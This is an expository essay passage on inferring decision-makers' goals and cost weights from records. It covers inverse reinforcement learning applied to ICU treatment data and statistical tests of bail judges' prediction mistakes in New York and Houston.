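In an invented example, a patient is either stable or has low blood pressure. Each hour, the clinician gives a vasopressor or doesn't.

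| State now | Chance of being stable next hour, with the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 45% | 5% |
| Stable | 95% | 85% |

Let an hour on the drug cost 1 and an hour of low pressure cost L, where a cost is a negative reward. The clinician gives the drug whenever the pressure is low and stops when the patient is stable. In the long run, the four possible policies give these results per 100 hours:

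| Policy | Hours of low pressure | Hours on the drug | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug when pressure is low (the clinician's) | 25 | 25 | 25L + 25 |
| Never | 75 | 0 | 75L |
| Always | 10 | 100 | 10L + 100 |
| Drug only when stable | 50 | 50 | 50L + 50 |

The clinician's policy is better than "never" if L is above 0.5 and better than "always" if L is below 5. It is better than the last policy for any value of L.

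A patient who recovers tends to stay stable for a while, so one hour of the drug avoids about 2 hours of low pressure in total, even if the patient never gets the drug again. This makes the drug worth giving if L is above 0.5. An analyst who looked only one hour ahead would count just the 40-percentage-point drop in the chance of low pressure in the next hour, and would conclude that the drug is worth giving only if L is above 2.5.

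Real patients have far more than two states, so nobody can list every policy. The maximum-margin algorithm finds the important rivals one at a time. In the example, it works like this:

1. Start with any rival policy, such as never giving the drug, and work out its results (75 hours of low pressure and none on the drug).
2. Find the weights, for a fixed overall size, that make the clinician's policy beat this rival by the widest margin. The clinician's patients spend less time with low pressure and more time on the drug than the rival's, so these weights treat the drug as good in itself. An hour of low pressure costs 2 and an hour on the drug costs −1.
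3. Find the best policy for those weights, which is to give the drug all the time, and add it to the rivals.
4. Find the weights again, now with both rivals to beat. An hour of low pressure comes out 1.54 times as bad as an hour on the drug, which makes the two rivals equally bad.
5. Find the best policy for the new weights. It is the clinician's own, so the algorithm stops.

The algorithm's answer, 1.54, is inside the range from 0.5 to 5, but the clinician's decisions fit 1 or 4 just as well. The algorithm returns 1.54 because of its rule about margins.

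### Three attempts with real records

Three studies have applied inverse reinforcement learning to MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. In *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) used the maximum-margin algorithm on the records of 17,898 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They defined each state by 46 features, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and the actions were five dose levels of vasopressors. They couldn't test other policies on patients, so they trained a neural network to estimate the results from the records.

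The inferred reward was higher for a high dose than for no drug when a patient had low blood pressure, a fast heart rate or few platelets (the cells that help blood to clot). Clinicians judged these patterns sensible. The best policy for this reward chose the same dose level as the clinicians 79 per cent of the time, but the algorithm had started from a program trained only to imitate the clinicians, which already matched them 80 per cent of the time. A reward for giving the drug when blood pressure is low also nearly restates what clinicians do, and does not show what they want the drug to achieve.

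In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) studied when clinicians take patients off a ventilator and how much of the sedative propofol they give. They first tried a method that, like the maximum-margin algorithm, compares the average results of policies, but it did not converge. They switched to a Bayesian method, which assumes that clinicians are more likely to choose actions with a higher long-run reward. It starts with all reward weights equally plausible, then assigns higher probability to those that make the recorded actions more likely.

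The reward had seven components, based on guidelines from a hospital in Pennsylvania, and the method inferred only their weights:

| Component | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs in the normal range | 0.26 |
| Sharp changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off it | 0.12 |
| Being off it with poor oxygen readings or settings | 0.08 |
| Another hour on the ventilator | 0.28 |
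| Going back on the ventilator | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors care most about stable vital signs and about the cost of each extra hour on the ventilator. (They call the latter a cost, though their published formula adds it to the reward.)

Yu and colleagues tested these weights on 141 admissions they had set aside, and the results give little reason for confidence in the weights. With the inferred weights, the program matched 53.9 per cent of the doctors' decisions, compared with 53.5 per cent when all seven components had the same weight. With three sets of random weights, it matched only 14 to 24 per cent, but Yu and colleagues report that learning was slow and unstable with those, so the program may not have found the best policies for them. The match on ventilator decisions alone was 99.7 per cent, but the data have a decision every ten minutes and the ventilator rarely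 changes, so predicting "no change" would probably score nearly as well.

Another limitation is that Yu and colleagues excluded patients who died, so we can learn little from the weights about how doctors weigh the risk of death.

### Goals defined by outcomes

Clinicians presumably choose a treatment for what it will do to the patient. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2020) therefore bases the reward on the outcomes a clinician could expect from each treatment. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, applied this idea to 9,404 intensive care stays of patients treated for low blood pressure. They trained a model to predict a patient's condition two hours after each possible treatment, then inferred a reward for the predicted condition.

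They tried two kinds of reward. In the linear one, more of something is always better or always worse. The other allows curves, so that a middle range can be best. Both matched about 75 per cent of the clinicians' decisions, but they disagreed about what clinicians want:

| Measurement | Curved reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate (builds up when tissues lack oxygen) | lower is better | higher is better |
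| Systolic blood pressure | higher is better | lower is better |
| Level of consciousness | higher is better | lower is better |

Nobody treating low blood pressure wants it to fall further, so the linear reward is clearly wrong, but a reader couldn't tell that from how closely it matches the decisions. Chang and colleagues warn that a good match doesn't show that a reward is right. Much of the match comes from a part of the training that at first pushes the program to copy clinicians. When the researchers removed that part from the version with the curved reward, the match fell to 13 per cent.

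They checked the rewards against clinical guidelines instead. The curved reward mostly agreed with the guidelines, although it favoured a systolic pressure of 200, which is dangerously high. This kind of check can expose implausible rewards, but analysts who keep only the rewards that agree with the guidelines can't discover that clinicians' goals differ from them.

### Rewards set by hand or learned from notes

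Many designers of programs that recommend treatments write the reward themselves instead of inferring it from doctors' decisions. The simplest reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. Others also score the patient's condition during treatment. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) scores sepsis patients on changes in lactate and organ failure, using weights that clinicians set in advance. For patients on a ventilator, it adds a fixed amount when oxygen saturation is between 94 and 98 per cent and subtracts half that amount otherwise, so a saturation of 93 per cent is penalized as much as one of 60 per cent. It scores blood pressure in a similar way.

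A reader can see these weights and object to them, which is harder with the output of an inference algorithm. But the designers may have little reason for the exact numbers. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, call the choice of weights largely ad hoc and warn that small changes in them can greatly change the policy. In their method, a language model selects measurements, clinicians check the selection, and the model then writes candidate rewards. The researchers choose among these candidates using fixed criteria.

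In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) took the objective from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies. A language model read the summaries for 25,370 intensive care stays and scored each stay from 1 (a sudden death that better care might have prevented) to 5 (a good recovery). Tan and colleagues then trained a reward function so that stays with higher scores would have a higher total reward. In the standard model they built on, a stay with a total reward of 3 has a 73 per cent chance of being better than one with a total of 2.

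Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The learned reward correlated more strongly than a reward for survival alone with the number of days patients spent alive without organ support (0.48 versus 0.38), and somewhat less strongly with survival. Tan and colleagues also trained a treatment policy on the learned reward. Patients whose care was closer to that policy recovered better, both in Boston and among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. This doesn't show that the policy would have helped the others, because doctors may have departed from it mainly with patients who were sicker in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

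This method doesn't require good treatment, because a summary can describe care that went badly. But the weights come from the researchers as well as from the doctors who wrote the summaries. The researchers' instructions to the language model define the five scores, and the training treats equal gaps between scores alike. The step from a prolonged, expected death (2) to survival with severe lasting damage (3) therefore counts as much as the step from a partial recovery (4) to a good one (5). Many doctors and patients would disagree, some giving more weight to the first step and others to the second.

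### Would more data help?

The 2021 review *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* calls inferring rewards an ill-posed problem, because the same policy can be best for many different rewards. As with the cervical screening protocol, more records of the same kind don't solve this. In the two-state example, any L from 0.5 to 5 would still fit.

Records of different patients could narrow the range. Suppose the drug gives some patients a 25 per cent chance of recovering in the next hour instead of 45. If the clinician treats them the same way, L must be between 1 and 3. If the clinician never gives them the drug, L must be between 0.5 and 1. This assumes that the clinician considers low pressure equally bad in both groups. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof of a more general result. If the environments in the data differ enough in how actions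 change states, the inferred reward will also work in new environments, even when the data don't determine it completely.

Some of the ambiguity would remain no matter which patients the doctors treated, but it does no harm. Suppose the reward also included a bonus of 10 each time the patient became stable and a penalty of 10 each time the pressure dropped again. Recoveries and relapses alternate, so the bonuses and penalties cancel out over a long stay and the best policy stays the same. *MEDR* describes the general theorem behind this.

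A different problem arises when the records omit information that the decision-maker had, such as facts a judge learned in court. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who choose between two treatments based on blood pressure, which isn't in the records. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would then treat the rarer choice as a mistake, and data from more patients would only make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

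What helps is recording more about each patient. Benac and colleagues measure how much an analyst would have to adjust the reward for each stay to make the clinicians' decisions look nearly optimal. They tested this on records of patients with low blood pressure from a newer version of the Boston database:

| What the analyst sees | Match without adjustments | Match with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
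|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.7 |
| Time and uninformative measurements | 55% | 91% | 13.6 |
| All recorded measurements | 63% | 89% | 5.6 |

Useful measurements reduce the adjustment by more than half, while uninformative ones hardly change it. The remaining 5.6 could reflect clinicians' unrecorded bedside observations, mistakes, or differences between clinicians. The method can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that the clinicians decided well.

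That assumption also causes the third problem, which is that the method can mistake a harmful habit for a goal. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that severely ill women are less likely than men to receive life support such as ventilation. If the clinicians in a database treat women this way, and the reward can depend on the patient's sex, the algorithm may infer that clinicians value ventilating a woman less than ventilating a man. More records would make the estimate of that difference more precise without showing whether anyone intended it. To look for such differences, Jeong and colleagues propose training a program on the care of one group, applying it to another, and seeing where its choices differ from the care those patients received.

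Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this problem goes beyond bias between groups. Their inferred weights matched 63 per cent of sedative doses for patients who had to go on a ventilator more than once, which the researchers regard as a sign of wrong decisions, and 45 per cent for patients who came off successfully the first time. The doses in the first group may have been easier to predict, but the weights did not match good care more closely than bad care.

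Data on patient outcomes could help here. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) look for situations in which clinicians make very different choices and trace the effects of each. If similar patients do worse after one of the choices, an analyst has grounds for calling it a mistake, provided the clinicians wanted those patients to do well. The analyst has to assume they did, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the treatment records can't show it.

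## Bail judges in New York and Houston: different weights, mistaken predictions or both

Bail decisions are simpler than intensive care decisions. Judges make them soon after an arrest and are not supposed to consider guilt or punishment. In most American states, they are supposed to consider whether the defendant would return to court and whether they would commit another crime, but in New York they are supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return.

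In a false positive, the judge jails someone who would have appeared in court. The average stay in New York City's jails is about two months, which costs the public around $5,000. Jailed defendants can also lose their jobs, and being in jail makes them more likely to be found guilty. In a false negative, the judge releases someone who then misses a court date. Judges often set bail as a sum of money instead of ordering detention, and researchers usually count a defendant who can't pay it as detained.

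### The riskiest defendants

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74 per cent of them, and about 15 per cent of those released failed to appear. The researchers trained a model to predict these failures from the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race. (They use "crime" as shorthand for failing to appear in New York, so their headline results about crime there concern missed court dates.)

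According to the 2017 working paper version, judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, for whom the model predicted a 62.6 per cent chance of failing to appear. Of those released, 56.3 per cent failed to appear, so even if the judges had noticed something reassuring about them, the risk was still high. A judge who knowingly releases people at that risk must have a cost ratio below 0.8, which means the judge minds a needless detention more than a missed court date.

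To test whether judges consistently detain the riskiest defendants first, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse and period see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 76.3 per cent. If judges detained people in order of risk, the stricter group would detain the riskiest of the defendants whom the lenient group released, and all of its extra detentions would come from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants. Only a third of the extra detentions did, and the rest came from across the whole range of risk.

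The same comparison gives a rough cost ratio. The stricter group detained 6.6 more of every 100 defendants, which is 8 per cent of the people the lenient group released, and this cut failures to appear by 9.9 per cent. The extra detainees were therefore about 1.2 times as likely to miss court as the average person the lenient group released. If that average was 15 per cent, as it was for released defendants overall, the extra detainees had a risk of about 19 per cent, and the implied ratio is a little over 4. The ratio is over 4 for one set of decisions and below 0.8 for another, which looks like the pattern in the heart attack tests, where doctors tested low-risk patients and passed over high-risk ones.

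Both figures could come from a mix of very different judges, each applying their own ratio consistently. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is unlikely, because some judges would have to release almost everyone and others detain almost everyone, and release rates don't vary that much.

Differences in skill could also distort the comparison, as they did with the radiologists. If the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous people with harmless-looking files, the people they released would be safer than their files suggest. To test for this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants the lenient judges had released, then used it to predict failures among those the stricter judges had released. The predictions would have been too low if the lenient judges had this skill, but they were about right.

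Another possibility is that judges meant to detain the riskiest defendants but set bail too low to hold them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears among people judges released without bail. In that group, 59.2 per cent of the riskiest 1 per cent failed to appear.

### What a better ranking could achieve

Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that if a court released defendants in order from lowest predicted risk to highest, it could detain as many people as the judges did with 24.7 per cent fewer missed court dates, or detain 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Either result would be an improvement however the two errors are weighed, because each reduces one error without increasing the other.

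These estimates depend on what detained defendants would have done if released, which the data don't show. This is the selective labels problem. The researchers assumed that each detained defendant would have missed court as often as released defendants with similar records. That is too optimistic if judges detained people for good reasons that aren't in the file. As a worst case, the researchers assumed that everyone the most lenient judges would detain was certain to miss court if released. The gains then fell to about 14 per cent fewer missed court dates or 19 per cent fewer detentions.

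Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, this time counting new arrests as well as missed court dates. Detaining defendants in order of predicted risk would have reduced these outcomes by 18.8 per cent at the same detention rate, or reduced detentions by 24.5 per cent without increasing these outcomes.

### A model of the judges that does better than the judges

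The researchers also trained a model to predict the judge's decision rather than the defendant's behavior. It was trained without data on who returned to court, so it captures only how judges typically respond to the information in the file.

They began with the people whom the most lenient judges released and compared three ways of choosing whom to detain next:

| Whom to detain next | Fall in missed court dates if detention rises by 6.6 points | Rise in detention needed for a 9.9% fall |
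|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges' actual choices | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Those whom the model expects judges to detain | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Those with the highest predicted risk | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The model of the judges did better than the judges themselves, as psychologists had found with models of other experts. This could be partly because it averages over many judges, which cancels out their individual quirks. But models trained on one judge's cases at a time also did better than the real judges.

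A judge departs from the model because of something outside the file, such as the defendant's manner, the lawyer's argument or the judge's own mood. If these factors helped judges predict who would return to court, judges should do better than the model. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the factors mostly add noise.

That conclusion is convincing if missed court dates are all that matters. But suppose a judge releases a woman despite her apparent risk, because she cares for a sick parent and jailing her would do unusual harm. That decision would also count as noise, although it comes from the judge's weights and not from a bad prediction.

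### What the judges might have wanted

Kleinberg and colleagues call this kind of problem omitted payoff bias. An algorithm can do better than judges on the outcome it predicts while doing worse on others the judges care about. New York's law rules out most other goals, but judges may pursue them anyway.

The researchers checked the most obvious other goals that judges might have. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also reduce new arrests by 11.1 per cent, and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 per cent. The share of detainees from racial and ethnic minorities would rise slightly, from 88.9 to 90.1 per cent. A court could keep that share at the judges' level and still get almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. But the records didn't include jobs or family circumstances, so the researchers couldn't check whether judges cared about those for their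 own sake.

They also never estimated any judge's cost ratio. Their evidence suggests that judges as a group rank defendants badly, but it doesn't show which judges do so or whether a judge with unusual but consistent values could have made the same decisions.

### Why any pattern of releases can be justified

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studies both of those questions using much the same New York records. He defines a judge as making systematic prediction mistakes if no combination of permitted weights and private information could make the judge's decisions the best ones given accurate beliefs about risk. Weights may differ between judges, and a judge may learn anything in court.

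Without further restrictions, no judge could fail this test. Suppose a judge releases many people who have missed court before, and 45 per cent of them fail to appear again. The same judge detains some people with clean records, of whom at most 35 per cent would have failed to appear. A cost ratio of 1 for people who have missed court and 3 for people with clean records would explain these decisions, even though they look mistaken. Those ratios give thresholds of 50 and 25 per cent, so the judge is right to release the first group and detain the second. The ratios would be strange, but nothing in the records rules them out.

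Rambachan proves that if the weights may depend on every recorded characteristic, an analyst can explain any pattern of releases as the choices of a perfectly rational judge, provided that the detained defendants could be at least as risky as released ones with the same recorded characteristics. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion by allowing any kind of irrationality, whereas Rambachan lets only the weights vary.

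Missing outcomes also make it hard to show that a judge made mistakes. If we know nothing about what detained defendants would have done if released, it could be that all of them would have missed court and the judge knew it, so no one was detained needlessly. The analyst therefore needs to limit both the possible weights and the possible values of the missing outcomes.

### The exclusion restriction

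To limit the weights, Rambachan assumes that some recorded characteristics affect only the judge's estimate of risk, not how bad the judge considers each error. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, a term that also covers the first section's separate assumption about how judges affect defendants' conduct. For example, an analyst might let the weights depend on the defendant's race and age but not on past missed court dates. A judge could then be harsher on older defendants on principle, but could treat defendants who have missed court differently only because the judge thinks they are more likely to miss it again.

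Rambachan suggests three ways to defend such an assumption. The analyst can point out that other researchers already make it, argue that it reflects what the law allows judges to consider, or try several versions and see whether the conclusion changes. If the defence is the legal one, a judge who fails the test may be predicting badly, or may be predicting well but applying weights that the law forbids. The analyst can't tell which from the data, but a court might want to correct either.

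The assumption can also fail because of facts outside the file. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give the example of family circumstances. These would be a problem if they made a defendant more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to detain them. The woman with the sick parent would be an example if caring for the parent sometimes kept her from court.

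### A test for ranking defendants wrongly

Take a group of defendants who are alike in everything that may affect the weights, such as young white defendants. The judge should apply one threshold to all of them. Everyone the judge releases has a risk at or below that threshold, as the judge sees it, and everyone the judge detains has a risk at or above it. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, two things follow for any smaller set of defendants within the group:

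- the share of released defendants who fail to appear can't be above the threshold
- the share of detained defendants who would have failed to appear can't be below it.

So no set of released defendants should have a higher failure rate than any set of detained defendants. A judge's private information can't explain an exception, because it would only help the judge release safer people and detain riskier ones.

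In an invented example, a judge sees 200 young white defendants, half of whom have missed court before:

| | Missed court before | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 60 | 80 |
| Released and failed to appear | 27 | 6 |
| Detained | 40 | 20 |

The failure rate among released people who had missed court before is 27 out of 60, or 45 per cent, so the judge's threshold must be at least 45 per cent.

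We don't know how many of the 20 detained people with clean records would have failed to appear, but we can use more lenient judges' decisions to set an upper limit. Suppose those judges see similar defendants and release 95 of every 100 with clean records, of whom 8 fail to appear. Even if the other 5 would all have failed, the total would be 13 per 100. Our judge released 80 such people and 6 of them failed, so at most 7 of the 20 detained people, or 35 per cent, would have failed. The judge's threshold therefore can't be higher than 35 per cent.

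No single threshold fits all of the judge's decisions, because the releases imply one of at least 45 per cent and the detentions one of at most 35 per cent. The corresponding cost ratios are at most 1.2 for the releases and at least 1.9 for the detentions. Whatever their ratio, the judge would have done better to detain more people who had missed court and fewer with clean records.

If only 25 per cent of the released people who had missed court before had missed it again, the judge would have passed the test, and the same reasoning would have put the threshold between 25 and 35 per cent and the cost ratio between 1.9 and 3. This reasoning uses the average failure rates only as limits on the threshold, which avoids treating an average case as a marginal one.

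The test also avoids the assumption that failed for the radiologists. Lenient and strict judges don't have to agree about who is risky, because the test uses the lenient judges' records only to set a limit on how many people in a group would fail to appear. It does require random assignment, so that all judges see the same kinds of people.

### How many judges failed?

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in a sample of 569,256 cases with white and Black defendants. Each judge had decided at least 5,000 cases, but sorting defendants by everything in the file would have produced over 130,000 types, with about four cases each in the whole sample. Rambachan instead trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort defendants into ten levels of risk. Rambachan then tested whether released people from the riskier half missed court more often than detained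 people from the safer half could have if released.

| Characteristics that may affect the weights | Judges who failed | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

When 25 judges are tested, a few will fail by chance, so the right-hand column is safer to rely on. It supports the conclusion that at least 20 per cent, or 5 of the 25, made systematic prediction mistakes. The bottom row has the most failures, even though letting more characteristics affect the weights should in principle make a judge's decisions easier to justify. This is probably because each version sorted defendants into different groups.

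The other judges may have made mistakes too. The limits on what detained defendants would have done if released are often loose, so a judge can rank defendants' risk badly and still pass the test. As with the doctors, researchers also can't tell from the records whether a judge overestimates everyone's risk in the same way.

The result also depends on which outcome the judges were trying to predict. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64 per cent of the judges failed. But New York told judges to consider only missed court dates, so a judge who obeyed could fail this version of the test without predicting badly. When the researchers instead assumed that judges could weigh missed court dates, violent crimes and other crimes separately, the figure was again at least 20 per cent.

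Both analyses stop in 2013. New York greatly restricted the use of bail in 2019, so they may not describe its judges today.

### Judges who react too little to risk

Rambachan then asked what kind of mistake these judges make. In one of his examples, 80 per cent of one group would fail to appear and 20 per cent of another. The odds of failing are 4 to 1 in the riskier group and 1 to 4 in the safer one, a sixteenfold difference. A judge who believes the risks are 67 and 33 per cent underreacts to risk, because the odds are then 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, only a fourfold difference.

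The judges who failed the test underreacted to the difference between the riskiest and safest tenths of defendants, wherever the New York data were informative enough to tell. For each of these judges, the largest violation involved the riskiest or safest fifth. When Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at defendants in the middle of the risk range, all the judges passed.

These results don't show whether judges are too fearful or too relaxed overall. A judge who believes that the risks in the example are 75 and 43 per cent sees odds of 3 to 1 and 3 to 4, which is also a fourfold difference. Both judges underreact by the same amount, but this one considers everyone riskier. If a judge applies the same weights to two groups, the weights cancel out in the comparison, so decisions can reveal the difference in perceived risk between the groups but not the general level.

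Rambachan and Ludwig also estimated how common mistakes were among the judges who failed the test before the correction for multiple tests. When race and age could affect the weights, an analyst would have to set aside at least 31 per cent of the median judge's decisions before any weights could justify the rest. The median judge's mistakes did as much harm as raising the failure rate of released defendants by about 10 percentage points. That seems very high, since only about 15 per cent of released defendants fail to appear. Random variation may have inflated both estimates, because chance differences between groups can look like mistakes.

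### Should an algorithm replace these judges?

Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could do better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases. Rambachan's results are less favourable to fully replacing judges with an algorithm, partly because he doesn't assume that detained defendants resemble released ones. He compares the worst outcomes consistent with the data under the judge and under the algorithm.

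In Rambachan's 2022 draft, replacing the judges who made mistakes with an algorithm that decided all their cases increased the worst-case measure of social benefit for most cost ratios that society might choose. For ratios between about 1.25 and 3.3 (thresholds of 44 to 23 per cent), the change either did not increase this measure or reduced it, by up to 25 per cent for some ratios.

The algorithm did badly at the ratios where it would have released about as many people as the judges did. Rambachan suggests that at those ratios the judges' own weights were close to society's, and that the judges learned useful things in court. If so, these judges may have had ratios between 1.25 and 3.3, at least for defendants of medium risk. This evidence is indirect, but it is the closest his results come to an estimate of the judges' weights.

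Replacing the judges' decisions only for the riskiest and safest fifths of defendants never did worse than keeping all their decisions, whatever ratio society chose. At some ratios, it raised the worst-case measure by up to 20 per cent. For judges who had passed the test, replacing all their decisions could again do harm.

"Never did worse" refers to the worst case, though. A rule can have a better worst case than a judge and still give worse actual results, if the judge's results are far above the minimum the data allow. The comparison also assumes that the algorithm makes the decision, but in practice a judge usually sees its advice and may ignore it.

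### Race

In Rambachan and Ludwig's sample, judges released 75.7 per cent of white defendants and 68.7 per cent of Black defendants. Some of this gap may reflect differences in risk, because 58 per cent of the Black defendants had missed a court date before, compared with 44 per cent of the white defendants. To tell how much of the gap is discrimination, we would have to compare Black and white defendants who were equally likely to appear in court.

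That requires knowing the average risk in each group, including the people whom judges detained. If a judge released everybody, researchers could calculate this average from that judge's cases, because no outcomes would be missing. No judge is that lenient, but researchers can estimate the average by extending the trend from strict judges to lenient ones up to a release rate of 100%. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses this method to study New York's judges. Rambachan cautions that such results can depend on the assumed shape of the trend.

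Even an exact measure of discrimination wouldn't show whether it came from how judges weigh errors or from what they believe about risk. A judge who detains Black defendants at a lower level of risk can make the same decisions as one who overestimates their risk. The same problem arose with the scans for blood clots.

Rambachan's test can't distinguish these two judges either, because when it allows race to affect the weights, it compares only defendants of the same race. For the same reason, a preference for one race over another can't explain why judges failed it. When both race and age could affect the weights, the largest violation involved Black defendants for three quarters of the judges who failed before the correction. These judges seem to have been particularly bad at telling risky Black defendants from safe ones, whether or not they were also harsher on Black defendants overall.

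### Houston: 21 magistrates with 21 rules

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied a similar decision in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Since a legal settlement in 2019, most people arrested there for minor crimes have been released automatically. In the more serious of these cases, a magistrate holds a hearing and chooses between a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and a secured bond, which requires money. The study covers 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates between 2020 and 2025, and they refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of them.

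For each magistrate, the researchers looked for a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that predicts the magistrate's decisions. The first question might be whether the defendant is under 25, and the next whether there have been earlier warrants. Because several trees often fit about equally well, the researchers collected all the good ones. About 18 per cent of decisions didn't fit any of the good trees for the magistrate who made them.

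The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these unexplained decisions. In every case they found an error on the form, a record from another county or a detail that the database left out. For instance, two men faced the same charge of assaulting a family member. The magistrate granted one a personal bond but refused the other, whose attack had been much more violent.

They then removed all the unexplained decisions and fitted new trees to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small tree now matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions, partly because the researchers had just taken out the ones that trees couldn't predict. Before that, the best tree reached 85 per cent for only 4 magistrates, though the two sets of trees weren't built in quite the same way. Magistrates also used information from outside the database most clearly in the removed decisions, so leaving these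 out makes the magistrates look more mechanical than they are.

The magistrates' rules differed a good deal. Age mattered for all 21 magistrates, earlier warrants mattered for 19, and being African American was among the 15 most important characteristics for 12. When the researchers applied two magistrates' trees to defendants aged 24 or younger, they produced opposite results 94 per cent of the time.

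To compare actual decisions, Manchanda and colleagues matched each case with two similar ones, one from the same magistrate and one from a different magistrate. The same magistrate made the same decision about 76 per cent of the time, and different magistrates agreed about 55 per cent of the time.

The researchers describe 55 per cent as close to random guessing, but that would be true only if magistrates granted half of the requests. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5 per cent of defendants at random would agree 71 per cent of the time. The pairs compared may have had a different mix of decisions, because removing the unexplained cases changed the proportion refused and some magistrates heard far more cases than others. Without knowing how often each magistrate refused, we can't say how much agreement to expect by chance. The difference between 76 and 55 per cent still suggests that a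 defendant's chances depend heavily on which magistrate is on duty.

### Why a rule is not yet a set of weights

The Houston study used no data on what defendants did after release, so it shows what the magistrates do but not how they weigh the two errors.

If one magistrate refuses personal bonds to people under 25 with an earlier warrant and another grants them, the stricter one may mind missed court dates more or believe these defendants are riskier, and the trees would be the same in either case.

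A rule can also reflect something other than risk or values. Some Houston magistrates tend to grant personal bonds to people whom the immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold. The paperwork suggests that the magistrates do this because they expect another authority to deal with the defendant anyway. Someone who read only the tree might conclude that they think such defendants are safe, or that they are especially reluctant to detain them.

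With outcome data, an analyst could go further, using the same reasoning as Rambachan's test. Suppose a magistrate grants personal bonds to one type of defendant, 12 per cent of whom then miss court, and refuses them to another type, at most 30 per cent of whom would miss court if granted them. If the magistrate judges risk correctly and weighs the errors the same way for both types, the threshold is between 12 and 30 per cent and the cost ratio is between 2.3 and 7.3.

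It would be difficult to find out how risky the defendants who are refused release are. Disagreement between magistrates would help, because people whom one magistrate refuses often go free under another. If all 21 magistrates followed the same rule, fewer defendants' release would depend on which magistrate heard their case, but an analyst would have much less evidence about whether the rule was good.

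## Bail judges given an algorithm's advice

Many American courts give judges a risk score before a bail decision, often with a recommendation that the judge is free to ignore. Some New York judges misranked defendants by risk, so better predictions should help. But a recommendation also depends on a threshold, and whoever sets it decides, knowingly or not, how bad a mistaken release is compared with a mistaken detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in their review of research on such tools, *Man and Machine*, call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

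A judge who overrides a recommendation may disagree with the prediction, the threshold or both.

### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) leaves the threshold out of the analysis. It covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and past arrests, and recommends detaining about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its release recommendations and 54 per cent of its detention recommendations. Judges' release rates varied from just over 70 per cent to more than 95 per cent.

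The researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. Suppose a judge releases 75 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm recommends releasing 84, so the researchers tighten its cut-off until it also releases 75. If 10 of those 75 would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge has made 2 more false negatives than the algorithm. Both detain 25 people, so the judge has also made 2 more false positives, and the algorithm's choices are better however one weighs the two kinds of error. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking and only wanted to be stricter would have released the same 75 people as the tightened algorithm.

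The judge will have detained some of the people the algorithm would release, so their outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues estimate these outcomes by extending the trend from strict judges to lenient ones, as in the study of racial discrimination in New York, but they do so separately for the defendants below each risk-score cut-off. Like Rambachan's test, this method doesn't require the judges to agree about who is risky.

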